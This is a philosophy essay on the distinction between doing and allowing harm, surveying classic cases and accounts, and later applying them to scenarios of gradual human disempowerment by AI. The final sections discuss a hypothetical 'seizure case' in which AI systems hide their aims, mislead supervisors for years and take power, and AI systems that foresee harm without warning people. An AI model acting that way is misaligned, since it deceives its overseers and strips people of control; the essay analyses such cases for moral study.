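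A standard pair of cases comes from Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013). A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late, so he drives on and the boulder kills Victor. In the other, the boulder blocks Bob's only route. He pushes it, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. Bob lives and Victor dies in both cases, yet most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder.

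Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, observes that almost everyone thinks it is worse to murder someone for the price of a winter coat than to withhold the same amount from Oxfam. According to Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, if doing and allowing harm were morally equal, the only options would be that we may kill to protect our own projects or that we must make constant sacrifices to save other people's lives.

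### What the distinction is not

Whether someone does harm or allows it doesn't depend simply on whether they move, though the everyday words suggest it does. An actor who stays home on the night of a performance spoils the play, rather than merely allowing something else to spoil it. A donor who calls her bank to cancel a monthly gift to a famine charity has acted, but if people starve as a result, she seems to have let them die. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a man who snatches a rich stranger's wallet to pay for an operation that would prevent his own disfigurement. The owner chases the man and takes the wallet back, but in doing so he only allows the disfigurement.

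Not everyone accepts these examples. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) bases his whole analysis on the distinction between action and inaction. On his view, an agent does harm when her most direct contribution to the harm is an action. But Quinn never explains what makes something an action. We can describe pushing the boulder as failing to leave it where it was. Without a principled reason to reject that description, his analysis relies on the judgement it should explain.

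Whether someone does or allows harm is also separate from whether they intend it. A driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and hits a pedestrian kills him without meaning to, while someone who lets a child drown to inherit his money intends the death but only allows it. The doctrine of double effect concerns the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it. The distinction between doing and allowing doesn't depend on how certain the harm is either. A poisoner who puts small doses in her victim's meals kills him if he dies, even if he had a 20 per cent chance of surviving. If only one person can water a plant and she neglects it, it is certain to die, but she still only lets it die.

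It is usually easier to avoid killing people than to save them, but not always. Throwing someone a lifebelt takes a moment, while a driver whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree with all his strength to keep his light vehicle from hitting a pedestrian. We also can't define doing harm as whichever kind of behaviour is worse, since that would make the doctrine true by definition. That definition wouldn't fit ordinary speech either, since people readily speak of killing in self-defence.

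### Would it have happened anyway?

Shelly Kagan, a critic of the doctrine, considers a simple test on which an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. By this test, a man who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, because the swimmer would have lived without him. A man who watches a swimmer drown only allows harm, because the swimmer would have drowned anyway.

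In Kagan's counterexample, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now the king, for food. The king refuses, and his brother starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and had enough to eat, so by this test the king killed him, when plainly he only let him die.

We might ask instead what would have happened if the agent had been somewhere else. Frances Howard-Snyder's reply, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, is the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. The revised test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. Imagining Franz at his post but unable to act doesn't help, since Hans would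 have taken over then as well. Kagan adds that the distinction disappears if we ask only what would have happened had the agent reacted differently. If a bystander who refuses to rescue a swimmer had reacted differently, the swimmer would also have lived.

Woollard traces these failures to an assumption all the tests share, that an agent who does harm must make the difference to whether it happens. Ordinary causes don't have to make that difference. A stone can cause a window to break even if another stone just behind it would have broken the window anyway.

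The tests are also morally appealing, because they suggest that people who let nature take its course have no more to answer for than people who weren't there. Jonathan Bennett thinks people believe this only because they are confused. Someone who says "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is admitting something about how she used her agency, and a person who had nothing to do with the harm has no such admission to make.

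### Counting the alternatives

Bennett's own proposal is to consider all the ways the agent could have moved at the time. If most of them would not have led to the harm, she is positively relevant to it, which is roughly what we mean by doing harm. If most of them would have, she is negatively relevant, which is roughly allowing it. A gardener who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, because almost anything else she did would have left it alive. If she leaves it in the path of a car, she is negatively relevant, because all but a few of the ways she could have moved would have left it to die.

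Quinn offers two cases against Bennett's account. In the first, if Henry keeps still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Nearly any movement would prevent it, so Bennett has to treat Henry's stillness as positively relevant, although Henry seems only to let Bill die. In the second case, a motion detector replaces the dust, so any movement sets off the explosion. If Henry waves an arm, Bennett has to call him negatively relevant, although he seems to kill Bill. Our moral judgements follow the ordinary distinction between killing and letting die. To save five other people, Henry could apparently let the dust settle, but he could not permissibly wave his arm at the detector.

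Bennett answers that we associate stillness with allowing only because producing a result so rarely requires staying still. He describes someone who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest. She will suffocate if he stays put, but any movement would let her breathe. Staying put looks very much like killing her. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a motionless person can't do harm, but it doesn't explain Henry's waving arm.

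Howard-Snyder's other counterexample is more damaging. An assassin named Sassan shoots a man while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could have saved the man only by turning his gun on Baxter. The man would have died if Sassan had done almost anything else, so on Bennett's analysis Sassan is negatively relevant to a death that he caused. Bennett suggested that most of the alternatives would have led to a later death. Howard-Snyder then adjusted the story so that Baxter's shot would have killed the man at the same moment.

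Bennett also thinks his analysis shows that the distinction has no moral weight of its own. He finds it obvious that it doesn't matter how many other movements would have led to the same death. He thinks the difficulty of avoiding the death matters instead, and this usually, but not always, favours the person who merely allowed it. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Woollard questions whether the number of movements is so obviously irrelevant, because a duty to move your body in one very specific way restricts your freedom much more than a duty to avoid one specific movement.

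### Chains of events

Foot begins with the way coroners say what somebody died of. They pick out a particular chain of events that led to the death, and we can then ask how a given person was related to it. Foot recognises four relations:

- *Initiating*: the agent starts the chain, for example by putting poison in a drink.
- *Sustaining*: she keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- *Enabling*: she removes an obstacle that would have stopped it.
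- *Forbearing to prevent*: she could stop it but lets it run.

Someone does harm by starting it or keeping it going, and allows harm by enabling it or choosing not to prevent it. Foot imagines a crew racing in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. They may leave behind a man in danger from some other disaster, but they may not drive over a man trapped on the path, because they are the only danger to him.

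This approach deals well with Sassan. Woollard (2008) points out in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* that the chain that actually ended in the man's death began when Sassan pulled the trigger, whatever Baxter would have done. It is less clear what to say about someone who fails to stop a chain she began, such as a poisoner who doesn't warn her victim before he drinks.

Quinn objects to Foot's account with the case of a helpful man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The helpful man let his neighbour die, but it seems odd to say that a fatal chain was already under way before he left. Woollard replies that the timing doesn't matter. A driver who passes a trapped man without freeing him has allowed the man's death, whether the boulder is already rolling or starts to roll hours later. The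 chain must be independent of the agent in some sense, but Foot doesn't explain what sense that is. Independence can't mean that the harm would have happened whatever the agent did, since the helpful man could have prevented his neighbour's death.

Woollard tries to fill this gap with her own account. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she gives the example of a man who dies because lightning strikes a tree, the tree falls on him and his skull is crushed. When we describe this chain of events, we don't mention that he wasn't wearing steel armour, even if it would have saved him. Woollard calls a fact *substantial* if it can be a link in such a chain. Facts about what happened are substantial, while facts about what was missing normally belong to the background. An agent does harm if a fact about her behaviour is a link in the chain leading to it, and merely allows harm if her behaviour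 matters only through background facts.

When Bob pushes the boulder, an unbroken series of substantial facts connects his push to Victor's death. When he drives on, the only relevant fact about him is that he didn't put his car in its way.

Absences can sometimes be links too. If someone pumps the oxygen out of a bedroom and the sleeper dies from a lack of air, the person who pumped it out has surely killed him. Woollard explains this by our normal presuppositions. We take it for granted that rooms contain air and that actors turn up for performances, so the absence of either counts as a substantial fact.

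In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's later book, Blair (2015) tests this with a war zone where bombs have been sucking the oxygen out of the air for years. Suffocation is no longer surprising there, so the next person to set off such a bomb would seem merely to allow the deaths that follow. Blair doubts that Woollard could even explain why stabbing someone is doing harm in a place where stabbings are common, since a stabbing victim also dies from an absence, the lack of blood reaching the brain.

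Woollard could answer that presuppositions concern what people may reasonably expect, which can differ from what they have learned to fear. People in the war zone are still entitled to breathe. But this answer builds a moral judgement into the definition, which makes the definition a poor starting point for an independent defence of that judgement.

### Whose barrier was it?

The hardest cases for all these accounts involve someone removing a barrier to harm. McMahan describes a person who jumps from a burning building after a firefighter sets up a self-standing net below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, he seems to kill her. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people at another building, he seems only to let her die. McMahan sees the same contrast between an enemy who sneaks into a hospital to switch off a respirator and a doctor who switches it off with official approval.

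On the usual reading of Foot, all four people enable harm and so merely allow it. On Quinn's analysis, all four do harm, because each contributes through an action. Quinn said his view might need special amendments for such cases, but he never supplied them. Treating every removal of a barrier as allowing harm is especially awkward for shootings. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger works by removing a barrier, so shooting someone with such a gun would count as merely allowing harm.

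According to McMahan, removing a barrier to harm counts as merely allowing the harm only if the agent provided the barrier and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet in operation. Suppose your accountant misunderstands you and is about to sign away 10 per cent of your income to save the people of a remote, impoverished village. If you ring to stop him, you merely allow the villagers to die, because you are withdrawing your own aid before it has begun to work.

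Woollard changes the example so that the money is in your bank account, and for over a year the interest has gone automatically to the villagers, who use it to buy food. The aid is working and needs no further effort from you, so by McMahan's rule you would be doing harm if you withdrew the money. Woollard thinks you would still only be allowing harm. But if the money belonged to the villagers, taking it would be doing harm. She therefore argues that whether removing a barrier does harm or allows it depends on whose resources the barrier consists of.

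She makes the same point with the boulder. If Bob's car is parked in the boulder's path and he drives it away, he only refuses to let his car protect Victor. If the car is Victor's, Bob does harm by driving it away, because he removes protection that belonged to Victor. This view fits most of the examples, but it means we sometimes can't tell whether someone did harm until we know who was entitled to what. For example, an owner who had promised the villagers a permanent income may have given them a claim to it, which the original donor never did.

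Samuel Rickless suspects that the enemy's malice is misleading us, and that removing a net is always a way of allowing harm. Experiments offer some support for his suspicion, since they suggest that moral disapproval affects whether people label something as doing or allowing harm. Woollard replies with a case that holds the motive constant. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. He may take his own net from under a stranger, but he may not take the stranger's. Other philosophers put removals in a third category, enabling harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, for example, think people must make greater sacrifices to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater sacrifices to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it.

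Ownership doesn't fully settle the moral question either. Many people would call the man a murderer if he took his own net away only because the heat might damage its expensive frame, but they wouldn't say this of someone who declined to put a net there. Woollard concludes that the distinction between acting and not acting also matters morally, separately from the distinction between doing and allowing.

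### Two cousins in the bath

Even a perfect definition would not settle whether the distinction matters. Rachels (1975) argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that it does not. He criticized the American Medical Association's policy, which let doctors stop treatment in some cases but forbade mercy killing. He thought this could be cruel, because a patient may die more slowly and painfully after treatment stops than after a lethal injection.

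Rachels imagines two men who each stand to inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but as he enters the bathroom he sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push him under if necessary, and watches him drown. The two men have the same motive and aim, and Jones can hardly defend himself by saying that he only let the child die. Rachels concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that it seems worse because murderers usually have bad motives, whereas most cases of letting die that we hear about involve humane doctors.

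Kagan opposes the doctrine, but he thinks this argument fails. It assumes that a factor which makes a moral difference anywhere must make the same difference everywhere, as though we judged an act by adding up a separate score for each factor. By the same method, Bob's two encounters with the boulder would prove that the distinction does matter. Richard Trammell adds that our intuitions may be too blunt to detect the difference. If you mix two different wines with green persimmon juice, you may not be able to taste which is which.

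Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. If the child could be brought back to life only by killing the man responsible, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Many readers will be less sure of this than of their judgment about the bath case, so it is weak support for the doctrine, but it does show that the two cases are not obviously equal.

Quinn's reply is the most useful because it corrects Rachels's reading of the doctrine. A right can be harder to override without its violation being worse. People have one right against the police entering their homes without permission and another against ordinary citizens doing so. The police can more easily justify entering, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. Similarly, killing may take far stronger reasons to justify than letting die, while an unjustified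 letting die is just as bad as an unjustified killing. Since Jones had no justification, his letting the child die can be as bad as Smith's killing. Foot makes the related point that adults have a duty to look after children, so Jones broke a strict duty just as Smith did.

### A say over one's own body

Rebutting Rachels's argument doesn't show why the distinction should matter. Foot explains it by distinguishing negative rights, which are rights against interference, from positive rights, which are rights to goods or services. Interfering with someone typically requires more justification than withholding help. This describes the pattern well, but anyone who doubts that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it will also doubt that negative rights are stronger.

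Quinn tries to explain why negative rights should come first. Suppose others could injure or kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose. He would then have no real say over his body, which would belong to the community to use in its best overall interest. Quinn concludes that a person's body is his own only if his say can outweigh other people's greater needs. Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain the priority of negative rights, because we could also give people a say by letting rights over the upper half of the body override rights over the lower half. That division would be arbitrary, but Quinn hasn't shown why his own isn't.

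Woollard answers by distinguishing two ways one person can intrude on another. In *causal imposition*, my behaviour affects something that belongs to you, as when a driver hits a pedestrian. In *normative imposition*, your needs place a demand on something that belongs to me, as when morality requires a driver to swerve into a falling tree to save a pedestrian. A car isn't really mine if other people may take it apart when it suits them, or if I have to hand it over whenever someone else needs it more. What belongs to a person must therefore be protected against both kinds of intrusion, and the doctrine provides this protection by forbidding people to do harm while often permitting them to allow it. Dividing rights by halves of the body wouldn't protect people from either kind of intrusion.

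The protection has limits. Woollard thinks that if a stranger has a heart attack, I must drive them to hospital, even if this seriously damages my car. But if there were so many exceptions that my authority over the car counted only in trivial matters, it would be mine in name only. The argument is most persuasive about bodies and weaker for wealth, as Woollard partly concedes, because many people's claims to what they own come from a history of oppression and exploitation.

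Samuel Scheffler defends the distinction without relying on ownership or on any particular definition. He argues that anyone who tries to live by moral requirements has to regulate her own conduct. Regulating it is something she does rather than allows, so she has already accepted a special responsibility for what she does. He then argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this responsibility. If they required people only to make the best use of every opportunity to affect the world, people would have to regard themselves and one another as mere instruments. Yet we hold people responsible by blaming them when they deserve it, whether or not the blame does any good. A consequentialist who thinks of blame as a tool will reject this last step. Even if Scheffler is right, he has shown only that we need some distinction of this kind, which could be Foot's, Quinn's or another.

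### Does it matter to the victim?

According to all these defences, the doctrine protects potential victims. Carlsmith, in *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?*, asks what the victims get from it. Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she arrives late. In one case, she passes Wilfred, who is hurt at the roadside and will die unless she stops. It seems she may drive on. In the other case, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and Maria can reach the hospital in time only by running him over. It seems she must stop, even though she will die.

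Carlsmith then supposes that Maria sees Wilfred from far off and can't tell which of these situations she is in, though her life depends on it. Wilfred doesn't care whether someone kills him or lets him die, because either way he loses his life, his family and everything he loves. Spending money to ensure that any avalanche that crushed him was one nobody had caused wouldn't help him, and Carlsmith suggests giving the money to his children instead. So it is hard to see for whose sake Maria must die at the bridge. We could say that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged, but this assumes that killing him is wrong in a way that letting him die is not, which is the point in question.

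Woollard's argument answers part of this. Carlsmith considers a package in which Maria may drive past an injured man in return for accepting that she may not run over a healthy one, but he doesn't see why the permission and the prohibition should go together. Woollard argues that they do because Maria's body would not belong to her if Wilfred could claim it whenever he needed it, and the same is true of his body and her needs.

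It is harder to say what Wilfred gains at the moment of his death. Perhaps he has reason to want authority over his body throughout his life, and the rule that saves him on the bridge is part of having it. Carlsmith could fairly reply that this is now an argument about the benefits of living under a certain rule. He does not object to such arguments, which he calls pragmatic. He objects only to treating the distinction as important in itself. If he is right, people still have good reason to observe the distinction, but they may revise it where it no longer serves anyone.

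### How much justification is enough

On either view, doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, but it can sometimes be justified. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people onto one where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised this version of the case, later concluded that the bystander may not do so. If most people are right, it is sometimes permissible to kill in order to save a greater number of people. Foot suggested that the trolley case is special because diverting an existing danger differs from creating a new one.

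Kamm varies the trolley case by putting five people on each track. If doing and allowing harm were morally equivalent, the bystander could choose either track, but it seems clear that she must not pull the lever. When pulling it would kill one person and save five, the same reason against pulling it may still apply but be outweighed.

The stronger justification needed for doing harm can be easy to meet. People may do a trivial harm to someone to spare themselves a great loss, and they must prevent a serious harm when they can do so by sacrificing almost nothing. A parent who lets a baby starve to save money on food only allows the death, but has behaved far worse than someone who kills an attacker to save her own life.

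## In a gradual loss of control, who does harm and who only allows it?

Philosophers usually test the distinction between doing and allowing harm on cases with one agent and one victim that last a few minutes. The drift case involves millions of agents over several generations, and the harm, a loss of control, is less obvious than a death. Shiller and Barnett might deny that this loss is bad overall, but we will assume that it is a harm, since otherwise there is no harm for anyone to have done. We will also assume that each person's contribution counts for something, though most are too small to make a difference by themselves.

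### Enabling harm

Most of what people do in the drift case weakens something that used to protect human influence, such as a wage, a legal rule or the habit of asking a person. Barry and Øverland put such acts in a separate category, which *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) illustrates by retelling three stories about a cart. In the first, Sue pushes the cart, which rolls downhill and injures Bill. In the second, the cart is already rolling and Sue doesn't put a rock in its way. In the third, which is most like the acts in the drift case, a rock is about to stop the cart and Sue takes the rock away.

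Nearly everyone agrees that Sue does harm when she pushes the cart and merely allows it when she fails to place the rock, whatever she knew or intended. People disagree about which she does when she takes the rock away. They are more inclined to say she does harm if she knew Bill would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone.

Barry and Øverland ask whether Sue is relevant to the injury because of something she did, and whether an unbroken causal process connects her act to Bill. She does harm if both are true and allows it if neither is. Taking the rock away is an act, but no such process connects it to Bill, so she *enables* harm.

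Barry and Øverland apply their account mainly to trade. In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, they describe a rich country that subsidises its food producers. Farmers in a poor country lose their market, and people there die of poverty. The subsidy prevents trade that would have kept those people alive, so the rich country enables their deaths. Barry and Øverland therefore reject the accusation, made in newspapers, that rich countries kill poor farmers by subsidising their own. Much of the drift case has the same structure, with human workers in place of the poor farmers and automated firms in place of the subsidised producers.

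Barry and Øverland argue that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In their example, a runaway cart will crush your leg unless you block it with a rock. You may use a loose rock, even if a stranger then dies because you didn't use it to save her. But they think you clearly may not take a rock that is already protecting her. Woollard finds this less clear. Enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it, however, when the aim is to prevent a greater harm. Barry and Øverland imagine a subsidy that saves 10,000 lives in one poor country and costs 1,000 in another. They think the subsidy might be permissible, though very few people would say we may kill 1,000 to save 10,000. If a company that sells cheap automated medical care only enables the loss of human influence, it could likewise defend itself by pointing to the lives it saves.

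### Five roles in the drift case

If an insurer replaces 200 claims handlers with AI, the handlers lose the spending power their wages gave them and the bargaining power they had because the insurer needed them. On Quinn's analysis the insurer does harm, because dismissing people is an action. On Barry and Øverland's analysis it enables harm. On Woollard's, the answer depends on whose protection the insurer took away. The insurer paid the wages from its own money, so ending them resembles Bob driving his own car out of the boulder's path, which allows harm even though it is an action. If the handlers had contracts guaranteeing their jobs, the protection was partly theirs, and the insurer does harm by removing it. This fits the ordinary view that breaking a contract needs more justification than making someone redundant.

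*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes competitive pressure that may give the insurer a good excuse. Barry and Øverland think reasons against enabling harm are weaker when people are only avoiding harm to themselves. If a gunman shoots at Sue, she may duck, even though the bullet then hits Bill behind her. A firm facing bankruptcy could claim that it is ducking too, but a firm that automates to increase a healthy profit could not. Even the firm facing bankruptcy has a weaker excuse than Sue, because each firm that automates puts more pressure on its rivals to do the same, while her ducking doesn't cause anyone to fire again.

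The developer of an AI system seems to start the process, which Foot would call initiating, a way of doing harm. But nobody loses a job to the system until a manager decides to use it. Courts face a similar problem when someone else's act comes between a defendant's wrongdoing and the damage. According to CLIC's *Legal causation*, part of an online guide to Hong Kong law, a new and independent event can break the chain of causation and free the defendant from liability. Managers decide freely, but their decisions are hardly independent of a developer who designed and advertised the product to bring them about.

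Someone else's free choice may not excuse the developer morally either. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) argues that one person can be fully blameworthy for what another freely does. On this view, it can be enough to intentionally create the conditions for the act and thereby cause it, even without threatening or deceiving anyone. This description fits a company whose business plan is to replace human workers much better than it fits a university laboratory that publishes an algorithm.

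The managers' responsibility also does not reduce the developer's. *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021) argues against the common assumption that people share a fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome. A person's responsibility depends on her own relation to the outcome, so two people can both be fully responsible for it.

Barry and Øverland go further and argue that enabling can be harder to justify when the harm passes through another agent. You may not give a loaded gun to someone you have good reason to think will murder with it, even if this is the only way to save your own life. Farm subsidies are different because the farmers who receive them only grow food. A developer who sells accounting software is like the government that pays the subsidy. One who sells surveillance tools to a regime that wants to crush protest is closer to the person who hands over the gun, and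 needs a far better justification, though both developers enable harm.

Suppose a legislature repeals two legal protections. One required a human to approve every dismissal, and the other required elected ministers to approve any regulation that AI drafts. Kulveit and colleagues expect such repeals to become easier as states need their citizens less.

Woollard thinks a new law can be a link in an unbroken chain leading to harm, even though the legislators exert no physical force on anyone. Whether removing a protection counts as doing harm then depends on whose it was. Voters' say over the laws that govern them doesn't belong to the legislature, so the legislature does harm by removing it, as someone would by driving away Victor's own car. The workers' protection is more debatable, since one could argue that the legislature gave it and may take it back. But unlike a donor who stops giving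 her own money, legislators use powers they hold on the public's behalf.

Other accounts are more lenient. On the usual reading of Foot, the legislature removes an obstacle and so merely allows harm. McMahan's test seems to give the same result, because the legislature provided the protection and it needs inspectors and courts to keep working. But the test would also seem to imply that a parliament that abolished elections merely allowed its citizens to lose power. That is hard to accept, so the test probably doesn't suit public institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Hall treats denying people resources as separate from both doing and allowing harm, and thinks the limits on it don't come from rights that people have before any political order exists. If he is right, we have to decide what a fair economy would guarantee the workers before we can decide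 what the legislature did to them.

**The legislature that never passes one** seems to allow harm rather than do it, because its inaction resembles Sue's failure to place the rock. It may still be committing a serious wrong, since a legislature has a duty to protect its citizens.

Existing law may not be neutral, however. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI has few equivalent costs. A legislature that keeps these rules unchanged continues to favour machines over people. In Foot's terms, it may be sustaining the process, which counts as doing harm.

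The philosopher Thomas Pogge would go further, because he thinks we contribute to harm when we impose social arrangements that foreseeably leave many people without their human rights, if a feasible alternative would avoid this. Barry and Øverland reply with an example in which 10,000 people in a poor country die of poverty each year if a rich country refuses to trade with it, 6,000 if the two trade freely, and 2,000 under a more generous scheme. On Pogge's view, the rich country contributes to deaths if it chooses free trade but not if it refuses to trade, although free trade saves 4,000 lives a year. This is a good objection to his view of trade, but it has less force when his view is applied to a legislature, which can't refuse to deal with its own citizens and already makes the rules they live under.

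**The citizen.** A woman stops paying her accountant and asks an AI assistant to do her taxes, choose her news and write her letters. She is withdrawing her own money and attention, so on Woollard's view she allows harm, while on Barry and Øverland's she probably enables it. Her subscription also helps keep the developer in business. But avoiding AI may put her at a serious disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more of culture and social life passes through AI, some of it may become inaccessible without an AI intermediary, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. She has the least to justify of the five, partly because she is also one of the people losing influence.

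### Letting oneself do harm

A transition that lasts decades gives those who contributed to it many chances to correct the results. Suppose a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she keeps quiet, she fails to stop her own earlier act from killing him. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have asked how to judge such cases of letting oneself do harm, and Unruh uses two variants in *Letting Climate Change* to show why this is difficult.

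In one case, the poisoner can either warn her victim or save two strangers from drowning. It seems she must warn her victim, although she would normally have to save the greater number. Persson uses the term *self-other divide* for the idea that we have a stronger duty to prevent harm from threats we created than from threats we didn't. If staying silent were merely allowing harm, it would be hard to explain why she should save one person instead of two.

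In the other variant, two people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by running over a stranger trapped on the road. It seems wrong for her to run over the stranger. Persson calls this the *present-self focus*, because what we do now seems to matter more than what we did earlier. If staying silent were equivalent to killing, she would be choosing between killing two people and killing one, and it would be better to kill the stranger. So letting oneself do harm seems worse than merely allowing harm, but easier to justify than doing harm.

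Unruh proposes to treat the poisoner's failure to save her victim as an unusual kind of allowing. When she makes that choice, she is only failing to prevent a death, but she has special obligations to the man because she has already wronged him by putting him at risk. These obligations place him ahead of strangers, but they don't permit her to kill anyone to save him.

Hanna rejected this explanation using the example of a violent sleepwalker. The sleepwalker ought to buy an expensive drug that will stop his attacks, even if he could prevent more harm by giving the money away, yet he hasn't wronged anyone. Unruh replies that we can also have obligations to people we will foreseeably wrong. For example, a woman who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before she goes out, even if the fare could save a life elsewhere.

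Persson suspects that special concern for our own wrongdoing is "repulsive moral self-indulgence", a wish to keep our own record clean. Unruh's proposal partly avoids this objection because it bases the poisoner's duty on what she owes the man, not on that wish. It is less clear why she should owe him more than she owes the drowning strangers if she poisoned him through no fault of her own, for example because someone had put arsenic in the sugar jar. Unruh thinks she should still go back and warn him, just as a lorry driver who blamelessly hits a child should take some responsibility for it.

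Unruh argues that real cases of this kind are common, especially when the harm lies far in the future. Suppose a government funds coal-fired power stations, and fifty years later it could prevent the resulting damage but doesn't. Although its ministers have changed, it is still the same institution, so it lets itself do harm. Its low present emissions don't excuse it. Similarly, if a city council won't replace the faulty railway switches it once bought, it lets itself do harm, while a pressure group that could have campaigned for new ones merely allows the harm, because it didn't make the original decision.

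A government that promotes automation could end up in the same position. Suppose it gives firms a tax credit for every job they automate. Thirty years later, few people earn a wage and most voters depend on state payments. The government could still tax AI firms and give people back some authority over public decisions, but it does nothing. On Unruh's view, it bears more responsibility than a neighbouring government that faces the same problem but never offered the credit. It should help the workers it displaced before it helps people with equal losses that it did not cause. But it may not help those workers by taking away another group's rights.

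The parallel isn't exact, because Unruh treats the funding of coal as doing harm, and the emissions physically change the climate. A tax credit works through firms' decisions and the labour market, so Barry and Øverland would probably say that the government only enabled harm. If it later failed to prevent that harm, it would be letting itself enable harm, which seems less serious than letting itself do harm. Unruh could answer that special obligations come from having wronged people, and that a government can wrong people by enabling harm to them, particularly if it ignored warnings. The case of the blameless poisoner suggests that even an honest mistake would create some obligation.

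Unruh also asks whether an agent may disable her own means of changing course. If people ought to reverse their wrong decisions, it seems they also ought not to make themselves unable to do so. Governments in the drift case might do this when they let AI run the tax office, the courts and the police. Once a government can no longer correct the results, it isn't even allowing the harm, since we allow only what we could have prevented. The powerless governments of 2150 would then not be to blame for allowing the harm, and any blame would fall on the governments that gave the power away.

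### Drifting is not the same as allowing

In the drift case, people take the steps that reduce human influence, even though the word "drift" suggests that they let something happen to them. The AI systems mostly do what their customers ask, while people dismiss staff, repeal laws and hand over decisions. Some of these steps only withdraw help that people were free to withdraw. Others, such as breaking contracts and taking away voters' powers, count as doing harm on Woollard's and Quinn's accounts.

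In the seizure case, humans made the takeover possible by building systems whose aims they didn't understand and, as Bales notes in outlining the argument for takeover, by giving them a great deal of power. If the systems are agents in their own right, their makers enabled the harm, but the systems did it. So although the drift case sounds more innocent, humans may do more of the harm in it than in the seizure case.

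This doesn't mean that people behave worse in the drift case. The makers in the seizure case may have enabled harm like someone who hands a loaded gun to a stranger, and few people in the drift case do anything so reckless. Many of them are also giving up their own influence, which is easier to justify than taking someone else's. But a legislature that repeals a protection can't excuse itself by saying that the loss of control was gradual or unplanned.

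The decision case is simpler. The officials transfer resources to AI successors by law, and if those resources belonged to the public, the transfer counts as doing harm on Woollard's account. The officials can still argue that the good of the successors' lives justifies the harm.

The AI systems in the drift case come closer to allowing harm. They are the same systems as in the seizure case, so they can presumably see where events are heading, but they give no warning. People are often permitted to allow harm because their bodies and belongings are theirs to use. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard points out that a driverless car's body doesn't seem to belong to it as ours do to us. She suggests that if the car is empty, we could require it to prevent deaths whenever possible without demanding too much of anyone. If the AI systems in the drift case feel nothing, the same reasoning suggests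 that designers could be required to make them warn people.

### Can an AI system do wrong?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can wrong a person or can only cause harm, as lightning does. Woollard discusses Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who think autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to people. They argue that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs or desires, that these require consciousness, and that machines will lack consciousness at least for the immediate future. Christian List argues instead that driverless cars can have beliefs and desires in the sense that matters for agency. He also thinks designers could make machines capable of moral judgement and therefore of moral responsibility, as he thinks corporations are.

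The systems in the seizure case hid their aims and misled their supervisors for years, so they seem more like agents than a force of nature. But a system might be very good at deceiving people without being able to make moral judgements. In that case it would be an agent of some sort, but we could not properly blame it.

If the AI isn't an agent, nobody else's choice comes between the makers and the harm, and releasing the system begins to look like pushing a boulder. Talbot and his co-authors find it hard to see how designing a machine to kill someone is less wrong than killing her yourself. The makers in the seizure case, however, didn't design their systems to take power. Quinn thinks we do harm through an object when we control it and intend what it does. For example, a train passenger does harm if he chooses not to pull the emergency cord, and lets the train run over a man on the track,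 so as to reach five other people in time to save them. The makers neither intended the takeover nor controlled the systems when it happened.

Woollard thinks Quinn's conditions are too narrow. If a car skids and the driver is too frightened to swerve, we say that she has hit the pedestrian, although she didn't intend to and did nothing at the time, because we identify drivers with their cars. We have no settled practice of this kind for AI. Woollard suspects that existing concepts may not determine who should count as doing what an autonomous machine does, so we may have to decide.

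Until we do, there may be a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes serious harm but can't be responsible for it, and the people involved have too little control to be responsible either. The victims might still have a complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks machines can violate a person's moral status just as humans can. If constraints against doing harm exist to protect victims, the seizure could breach humanity's rights even if nobody was to blame.

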